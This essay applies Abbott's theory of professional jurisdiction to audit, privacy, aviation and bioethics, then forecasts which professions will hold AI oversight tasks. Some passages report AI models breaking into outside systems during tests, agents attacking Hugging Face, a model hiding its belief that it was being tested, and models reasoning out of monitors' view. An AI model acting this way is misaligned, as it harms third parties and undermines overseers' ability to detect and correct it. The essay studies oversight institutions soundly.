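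Missing data make even the good ratios doubtful. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but the employer doesn't know the sex of another 20 applicants. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate was 45 / 120 = 0.375, and the ratio was 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share was 28 per cent if the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the rest. Some audits used scores from a random number generator instead of data from real applicants.

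#### Who counts as an auditor?

Eleven auditors produced the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each did 20 per cent of them, and BABL AI did 16 per cent. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people working under the law and found four overlapping jobs: preparing companies for an audit, doing the audit, advising on how to fix problems, and certifying that another firm's audit was sound. The interviewees based their claims to expertise on social statistics, software engineering, human resources or occupational psychology.

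People who audited hiring systems disagreed about what an auditor may do. One said working closely with clients on their data led to a better audit. Others thought an auditor shouldn't give advice, and two refused the title because they sold advice, which paid better. Some cited Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on selling other services to audit clients. Accountants became subject to that ban only after Enron, and the auditors of hiring systems had no professional body that could impose a similar one on them.

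The work also fell at both extremes that Abbott considered unsafe. Calculating the ratios is so routine that an auditing firm built software to do it, as *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes. But the law left the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024). Software vendors often held the data and had no duty to hand it over. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that anybody acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

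Several proposals for auditing algorithms follow the accountants' model. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) models bias audits on financial ones, and Groves and colleagues suggest an oversight board like the one Sarbanes-Oxley created. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warned that audits were unlikely to make anyone accountable without supporting institutions of this kind.

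New York gave enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Its commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the department "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). That December the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. Three-quarters of test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

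The professions could still compete for this work again. The department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the practices the department now scrutinises. If the department begins fining employers, auditors will have more clients and larger firms may become interested in the work.

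### Privacy officers

Privacy officers work inside the companies they check, as most AI safety staff do. Germany has required many companies to appoint data protection officers since 1977. In the United States the job grew without such a law. Company lawyers mostly handled privacy until the late 1990s, when the Federal Trade Commission began treating broken privacy promises as deceptive business practices. From 2003 a California law also made companies tell people when hackers had taken their data, which made technical failures publicly embarrassing.

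Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, law scholars at Berkeley, interviewed leading privacy officers for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They found that vague American standards had increased the officers' influence. Executives couldn't look up what the Federal Trade Commission would consider unfair next year, so they involved privacy officers, who could make a good guess, in decisions about new products. In France and Spain, where the job was more about satisfying detailed rules, officers tended to have less say in the business. Germany combined detailed legal duties with influential officers, so detailed rules do not always reduce officers' influence. The interviewees were also people their peers considered leaders, and they may have overestimated how typical their influence was.

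Privacy officers organised early, and their association, now the International Association of Privacy Professionals, dates from 2000. It sells training and examinations. In 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer and forbade them to dismiss the officer for doing the job. The association had about 50,000 members by 2019. In 2024 it introduced an examination for AI governance staff, which gave its members a credential in the new field before most of their rivals had one, though no law requires anyone to hold it.

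Employers in Europe can't legally dissolve the job of data protection officer, a protection that the ethics workers at Meta and Twitter lacked. The officers still only advise, while executives decide whether to launch a product and lawyers handle the disputes that follow.

### Boeing's engineers

Aviation regulators went further and let company engineers act for the state. The American government began certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, but it never had enough engineers to check every part of every design. In 1950 Congress let it delegate checks to private individuals, often employees of the manufacturer, who signed documents on the regulator's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose and supervised these engineers itself until 2005, when it introduced a system that let approved companies choose them and manage their work.

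In Abbott's terms, this is subordination, but the subordinates knew more about the aircraft than the people directing them. For the 737 MAX, Boeing designed software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply. Late in development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, even though a single faulty sensor could trigger it. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

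A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that FAA officials had not fully understood the software when they certified the 737 MAX. It also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the responding engineers who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve these engineers individually and forbidding managers to interfere with them, but it kept the system of delegation. The FAA took back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and returned part of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

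Delegation had worked for decades while air travel became much safer, so one disaster doesn't prove that it always fails. But the crashes are a reason to check whether a regulator that delegates still has enough experts to recognize its delegates' mistakes.

### Theologians and bioethicists

The sociologist John Evans applied Abbott's model to bioethics in *Playing God?* (2002). In the 1960s some biologists were openly discussing how to improve the human species through genetics. Theologians were among the first to challenge them, asking what sort of beings people ought to become. Scientists worried that Congress might pass restrictive laws, and they preferred government advisory commissions.

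In 1972 the public learned that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. In response, Congress set up a national commission in 1974 and required boards to review government-funded research on people. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

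Officials could apply these principles without agreeing on religion. A board could ask whether a patient had given informed consent, whether the likely benefits outweighed the risks, and whether researchers had chosen their subjects fairly. In Evans's account, officials stopped asking whether the goal of the research was good. Bioethicists, many of them philosophers, became the recognised experts on the principles, and theologians lost their place in official debate. Psychiatrists had earlier replaced clergy in much the same way as the people who defined everyday unhappiness.

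Theology lost more as a discipline than individual theologians did. Several founders of bioethics had trained in theology and kept working by adopting the new language. Bioethicists won what Abbott calls intellectual jurisdiction, but they did not take over the decisions, because doctors and scientists filled most of the seats on the review boards.

### What the cases have in common

| Work | Early claimants | What opened the contest | Who does it now | Settlement | Time taken |
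|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Shareholders in Britain | Company law of 1844; US Securities Act of 1933 | Accountants | Full jurisdiction, in the US under a public board since 2002 | 104 years in Britain, months in the US |
| Online platforms | Researchers and campaigners | Digital Services Act, 2022 | Mostly large accounting firms | Near-full control of the audit; the Commission enforces the law | About 2 years |
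| Hiring software | Civil rights advocates | Local Law 144, 2021 | Small specialist firms | None yet | 5 years so far |
| Personal data | Company lawyers in the US | Federal enforcement from the late 1990s | Privacy officers, many of them lawyers | Advisory, with legal protection in Europe | About 20 years |
| Aircraft | Government inspectors | Certification law of 1926 | Company engineers, under the FAA | Subordination | 24 years to a law on delegation |
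| Medical research | Theologians | Genetics debate of the 1960s; Tuskegee, 1972 | Bioethicists for principles, review boards for decisions | Intellectual jurisdiction | Under 20 years |

Contests over oversight work ended fastest where a group already had trained staff when the law created the work. The clearest examples are American accountants in 1933 and the big firms in 2024. The big firms did not take up the work in New York, perhaps because few employers needed an audit and the required calculation was small. The main exception is bioethics, where the winners formed a new occupation during the contest.

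The people who first raised a problem rarely kept control of it. They tended to ask a broad question, but the organisations that had to act needed a narrower one that different people could answer in the same way. For example, theologians asked about the purpose of human life, but review boards ended up with a consent form. Employers similarly ended up with a table of ratios after civil rights advocates called for fair hiring. Aviation stayed closer to its original question of whether the plane is safe, probably because a crash is hard to hide and investigators can usually find the cause.

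A profession seldom lost its work after a serious failure. Governments added supervision instead. Accountants still audit companies after Enron, and Boeing's engineers still sign on the FAA's behalf. Individual firms had less protection. Arthur Andersen collapsed after Enron, and FTI lost its client after criticising it.

In most of these cases, the organisation being checked pays the people who check it. The safeguards for their independence vary widely, from a public board for accountants to a rule against dismissing data protection officers. New York's hiring auditors need only be financially independent, and nobody inspects their work. Six cases are too few to show which safeguard works best.

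### The missing cases

The four older cases are well known because each produced an occupation with its own associations, textbooks and historians. Studying only successful professions would make early trained staff look like a cause of success, even if many failed groups had them too. The ethics teams that technology companies dissolved also had staff and budgets. The US Congress had its own experts on the effects of new technology in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995.

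The cases in the table are also not fully independent. The accountants who audit platforms come from the firms that audit company accounts, and several people who tried to reform hiring audits copied the rules for accountants. Two rows may therefore reflect the same profession's success.

In other fields the government kept the work. Since 1962 American drug companies have had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine works, and doctors, pharmacologists and statisticians on the agency's staff judge the evidence. Since 1992 the companies have paid fees that help fund these reviewers, but they can't do what X did with its auditor and replace a reviewer they dislike.

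## A forecast of which professions will own AI oversight

Several occupations already do parts of AI oversight, but most of the laws that will divide the work among them have not taken effect yet. The forecast below is inferred from the record so far and does not come from any source. Its probabilities are judgments, and a well-informed reader could reasonably change most of them by 10 or 15 percentage points.

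This forecast covers seven tasks at the largest frontier developers, mainly in the United States. A group holds a task if it does most of the work, directs the people or AI systems that do it, or signs the result. A group holds the auditing task if it signs more than half of the audits that a law or government agreement requires.

| Task | Likeliest holder by 2030 | Likeliest holder by 2035 | Expected settlement |
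|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Developers' own evaluators (80%) | The same (60%) | Intellectual jurisdiction: evaluators control the methods, AI systems run most tests |
| Attesting to compliance | Accounting firms that hire evaluators (60%) | Accounting firms, with evaluators signing a separate technical opinion (40%) | Subordination, then division of labour |
| Writing model rules | Companies' model behaviour staff (75%) | The same (50%) | Division of labour with lawyers; ethicists advise |
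| Deciding on release | Company executives (75%) | Executives, with a government veto over some models (45%) | Full control, then a division between company and state |
| Securing systems | Security specialists (95%) | The same (75%) | Full jurisdiction |
| Investigating incidents | Developers' security and alignment staff (65%) | A government investigation body, in serious cases (40%) | Division of labour, then subordination to the state |
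| Daily monitoring | Security staff, using monitors that alignment researchers build (70%) | The same (55%) | Intellectual jurisdiction for alignment researchers |

Every 2035 figure is about 15 points lower than it would otherwise be because AI may have changed all of these occupations beyond recognition by then.

### Scoring the candidates to sign audits

Attesting to compliance is the most evenly contested of the seven tasks. Abbott's model has no formula for weighing one group's strengths against another's, so the scores below are a crude substitute. On each criterion, a group scores 0 if weak, 1 if middling and 2 if strong.

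| Group | Abstract knowledge | Legal standing | Workplace position | Public trust | Supply of people | Independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Evaluators | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Lawyers and compliance staff | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Security specialists | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Government inspectors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
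| Ethicists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Evaluators get 2 for knowledge because they can judge whether a plan for controlling AI agents would work, while accountants can mostly judge whether the company followed it. Both get 1 for legal standing because Illinois law calls for auditors with both kinds of knowledge but doesn't require a licence for either. Compliance staff already work inside the company, which raises lawyers' score for workplace position, but they act for the company, so lawyers get 0 for independence. Developers can't choose or replace government inspectors, although politicians can. Ethicists get 0 for knowledge because the frontier laws hardly cover their subject.

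The public trust scores are based on general reputation, not on a survey comparing the six groups. Accountants get 2 because investors and regulators still act on their signed reports, even after Enron. The supply scores are also rough, though it is safe to assume that the large accounting firms have far more staff than all the evaluators combined.

Evaluators' independence is hard to score because developers control what evaluators may see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluator METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but the reviewers had only Anthropic's own report to work from.

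METR saw much more evidence for its next project, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided internal benchmark scores, computing figures, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

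Readers therefore got METR's verdict without most of the grounds for it. Investors likewise see a financial auditor's opinion but never the working papers. A public board can inspect those papers and punish the accounting firm if they are bad, but nobody does this for METR. However, accountants depend on fees from the companies they audit, so both groups score 1.

Evaluators could soon gain a point for workplace position. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company. They would have access comparable to the company's internal risk assessment teams', and would verify safety practices and report incidents. If other developers did the same, evaluators would have 7 points to the accountants' 8.

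Changing the weights shows how much the result depends on them:

| Weights | Accountants | Evaluators | Lawyers | Security | Government | Ethicists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Knowledge counts double | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Independence counts double | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Supply left out | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Supply left out, knowledge double | 7 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
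| Supply left out, independence triple | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |

Accountants rank first as long as the forecast counts how many people each profession can supply. Without that criterion, they tie with evaluators, and giving knowledge slightly more weight puts evaluators first. Government inspectors rank first only if independence matters much more than every other criterion, which is roughly the priority Congress gave it in the approval of medicines.

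Adding up scores lets a group make up for a lack of knowledge with other strengths. Accountants are trusted, numerous and fairly independent, so they would get 5 points for testing models, even though most of them know nothing about it. A group that scores 0 for knowledge should therefore be excluded, whatever its total.

The 60 per cent forecast for accountants is based initially on earlier cases. Three audit regimes had a real contest over new work. Large accounting firms took most of the work in two of them, American company accounts and European online platforms, but not in the third, New York's hiring software. That is a rate of 67 per cent, from a tiny sample. The accountants' lead in the scores supports a similar figure. The forecast is a few points lower because Congress could still create a federal licence with criteria that favour evaluators.

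### When AI systems do the testing

The accountants' main advantage is that they can send many people, but AI systems are reducing the number the work needs. METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. On new, harder tasks, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

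If that rate continued, models would reach tasks of about 2,000 hours, a working year, after a little over six more doublings. That would be in the autumn of 2028, when Illinois auditors would still be in their first year of work. The rate looks fairly solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the human testers took, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The task lengths were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

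More importantly, progress on such tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from METR's measure with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks that models completed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. That gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate. Naam thinks the real delay is longer because the gap is growing.

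For oversight, it is useful to distinguish work that a computer can check from work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, which is the evaluators' own job, and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. AI systems will probably match evaluators at this part of their job in a few years.

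Machines are already taking over the job of running the tests. Anthropic used to rely partly on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a method that would match all of the bounty's hundreds of participants at getting past its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that an automated system met the goal in October, almost three months early. The company made this comparison itself, and the comparison covers one kind of attack on one kind of safeguard.

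Investigators also depend on AI because there is so much to read. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A person who spent one minute on each of those 9.2 million would need about 80 years of full-time work.

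An earlier search by AI agents had missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. Anthropic found them while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. The company might have found the gap anyway, but in this case an outsider's request led to the discovery. This is a good reason to keep people who can ask awkward questions, even if they read very few of the transcripts.

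#### How often is often enough?

Automation also makes the developers faster. METR's November assessment estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in the period before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply for the company's researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation has four steps:

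1. Progress comes from more computing and from better algorithms. If better algorithms alone explain the doubling, they must be arriving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour has sped up, labour must have risen by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. The easy improvements run out sooner at this pace, so keeping it up takes still more labour.
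4. The result is a speed-up of roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff have informally put their own at about 12.

Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. At that rate, an annual audit would have to cover the equivalent of a decade of research. The estimate is very uncertain, but even a threefold speed-up would make annual audits look infrequent. Auditors will have to rely on AI systems that check continuously, and the supply of human auditors will matter less.

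The forecast for 2035 therefore gives accountants only 40 per cent. With supply left out, they and the evaluators had 6 points each. Accountants should keep a small advantage because they will probably have been signing audits for seven years, and earlier professions seldom lost such work. Evaluators get 30 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent covers government inspectors, other groups and radical change, with 15 per cent for radical change alone.

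Auditors will also need AI systems, and the best ones come from the companies under audit. An evaluator may end up testing Claude with Claude, or with a model from a competitor that would benefit if Claude failed. None of the audit laws has a rule about this yet.

People will probably go on signing the reports, because a court can fine a firm and a professional body can expel a member, but neither penalty works on a model. Accountants and lawyers have also shown that they can adapt. Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring (*How Professionals Adapt to Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) studied mid-sized English accounting and law firms between 2018 and 2020. The professionals defended their own work against AI while also collaborating with other groups on new services that used it, and each effort tended to make the other necessary or easier. The AI in the study mostly searched and sorted documents,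 so the findings are weaker evidence of how professionals would adapt to systems that can do a week of skilled work.

### Who monitors the models day to day

Developers mostly monitor an AI agent by having another AI system read its outputs and written reasoning. This works less well when a model does more of its thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

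Anthropic's interpretability researchers have therefore moved towards tools that read a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces one that starts with two copies of the model under study. The first copy takes a list of numbers from inside the model and describes it in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about what the model was doing.

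Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool showed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An auditor who read only the transcripts would have missed these cases. AI agents with the tool were also better than those without it at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. However, the tool's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods.

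Some of the monitors Anthropic uses in production are now based on tools that turn internal activity into text, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. This suggests that alignment researchers will build the monitors and decide what an alert means, while security staff, who are used to watching systems around the clock, will handle most of the alerts. There is a 30 per cent chance that this forecast is wrong by 2030, mostly because the alerts may be too hard for anyone else to interpret, in which case alignment researchers would keep running the monitors themselves.

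Somebody outside the company also has to know how good the monitors are. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes efforts to measure this and to find regular laws for how the effectiveness of automated monitors changes. If these efforts succeed, evaluators will have the kind of abstract knowledge that Abbott thought wins work for a profession.

### The remaining tasks

Developers' own evaluators get 80 per cent for testing because they have each model first and can examine it during training. Outsiders usually get access later and for less time. Government institutes and outside evaluators share the other 20 per cent about equally. In the scoring, evaluators get 7 points for testing, with 2 each for knowledge and workplace position, and government inspectors get 6. The small gap is partly misleading, since the people who test models at the British institute are also evaluators, with a different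 employer.

Hiring outside evaluators also has risks. All four of the incidents in Anthropic's assessment happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A mistake in the set-up connected Claude to the open internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation. The public may wrongly judge the whole occupation by one company's errors.

That mistake was an ordinary security failure, which is why the prediction about security specialists is the one most likely to be right in this forecast. They already control networks, passwords and test environments at every developer, and no other group is seriously trying to take over that role. AI systems may do much of the work by 2035, and the forecast assumes that security specialists will direct them.

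Incidents are harder to assign because they usually have more than one cause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the company's incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In Abbott's terms, Anthropic accepted two diagnoses and so created work for both security staff, who secure the test environment, and alignment researchers, who change how the model behaves.

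Outside evaluators have so far worked at the developer's invitation. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and another research non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days on site after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Air crash investigators, by contrast, don't need an airline's permission. A government body with similar powers over AI developers is most likely to be in charge of serious cases by 2035, with a probability of 40 per cent, because governments have often created such bodies after public disasters and the White House has already asked for a system of incident reports. Developers' own staff are the next most likely, at 35 per cent.

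The people in charge of writing model rules will probably change little, because nobody outside the company can easily take over the training that gives the rules their effect. Lawyers will probably take over the parts of this work that legislatures require, while ethicists and philosophers outside the company will mostly advise.

Executives decide by default whether to release an AI system. Evaluators, lawyers and other professions can affect that decision only through executives or the state. A government veto in the United States would require an act of Congress, which usually acts slowly, so the chance of one by 2030 is about 20 per cent. The chance is higher by 2035 because a serious incident before then could quickly build support for a veto, and because some developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, already support one.

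The employer's hiring model falls outside nearly all of this. European duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 and should give equality lawyers and bias auditors steadier work. But the clients of these lawyers and auditors will be firms that sell or use hiring software, and frontier developers will have little legal reason to employ them.

### Critics of the idea that professions own work

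Some sociologists would reject the question of which professions will own AI oversight. Gil Eyal argued in a 2013 article, "For a Sociology of Expertise", that Abbott's model explains who controls a task but not what it takes to get the task done. Eyal separated experts, who are people, from expertise, which is a network of people, tools, ideas and institutions. He used the rise in autism diagnoses as his case. Parents, psychologists and behavioural therapists developed a way to recognise and treat autistic children, with checklists parents could fill in and therapies they could carry out at home. Psychiatrists lost exclusive control over autism, but no other profession gained it.

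An audit of an escaped agent similarly needs the security team's logs, a monitor built by interpretability researchers, an AI system to read the transcripts, an evaluator to judge the model and an accountant's rules of evidence. Whoever signs the report may have contributed less than anyone else. Eyal's argument means that signing is a poor measure of influence, though it does not contradict the forecast about signatures. The developer supplies the logs, the monitors and often the AI system, so it could have more influence over the result than the accountant or the evaluator.

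Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade make a different criticism in "The Society of Algorithms" (2021). They describe a "coding elite" of software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors, whose power comes from technical control over digital systems. If they are right, arguments between accountants and evaluators matter little, because both groups examine only what the coding elite lets them see. Anthropic's redactions are consistent with this view.

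In reply, *How is digitization changing work?* accepts that software has changed almost every job but objects that analysts conclude too quickly "that coders rule us". The history of safety teams supports the objection, since Leike and his colleagues at OpenAI were highly skilled coders and the company still dissolved their team. Also, if AI can multiply a researcher's work by ten, the ability to write code is no longer scarce, so authority over the models and the chips they run on is what counts. Investors and executives have that authority whether or not they can code.

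The most serious challenge to this forecast is that companies and states hold the power, and professions do only what they allow. Much of the evidence supports this view. Developers set the terms on which METR works, X replaced the auditor that criticised it, and the American government dismissed the head of its own testing centre within days. The forecast is consistent with much of this view, since only one task, security, goes entirely to a profession, and even security specialists work for the company's managers.

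Abbott's model still helps to explain who does the work under those managers and officials, and the choice of profession can matter because accountants and evaluators find different problems. A good test of the power view would be a case where an auditor refuses to give a clean report on a model that both the developer and the government want to release. The profession has some power of its own if the developer then changes its plans, but not if the developer replaces the auditor and goes ahead with the release.

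### Events that would change the forecast

Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and their choices will be the first useful evidence for this forecast. The chance that accountants hold attestation by 2030, now 60 per cent, should rise to 70 per cent if at least four of the companies choose accounting firms and fall to 45 per cent if at least four choose evaluators.

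Congress could change this forecast by overriding state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have displaced much of that law. A similar federal law passed before January 2028 could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one begins. If it put no other audit requirement in their place, the accountants' figure should drop to about 45, because developers would be freer to hire whomever they liked.

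| Forecast for 2030 | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' evaluators hold testing: 80% | At the end of 2027, outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic still only review the company's own tests: 90% | By the end of 2028, American or European rules require outsiders to run the main tests: 60% |
| Accountants hold attestation: 60% | Accounting firms sign at least half of the first Illinois audits, in 2028: 75% | Evaluators sign most of them: 35% |
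| Company staff write model rules: 75% | By the end of 2028, OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their rules again and their own staff had the last word: 85% | By then, an outside body has a binding vote on the rules at either company: 55% |
| Executives decide on release: 75% | The Congress that ends in January 2029 passes no power to block releases: 85% | It passes one: 35% |
| Security specialists secure systems: 95% | The internal standards due on 31 January 2027 make security chiefs responsible for containing models: 97% | By the end of 2028, a leading developer gives that job to its alignment researchers: 85% |
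| Developers' staff investigate incidents: 65% | New York and Illinois receive incident reports during 2027 and investigate none of them: 75% | By the end of 2028, a permanent federal body can demand a developer's logs: 40% |
| Security staff run daily monitoring: 70% | By the end of 2027, two leading developers report that their security teams handle most alerts: 80% | By the end of 2028, monitors that read a model's internals are the main line of defence somewhere, and alignment researchers run them: 50% |

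The 2035 figures depend more on what AI can do than on any statute. METR's staff could provide the clearest sign by repeating their experiment with AI-designed evaluations. If they use such evaluations in their regular work by the end of 2028, the chance that human evaluators still control testing in 2035 should fall from 60 per cent to about 45 per cent. The accountants' chances would hardly change, because their claim to a role never depended on being able to design the tests.
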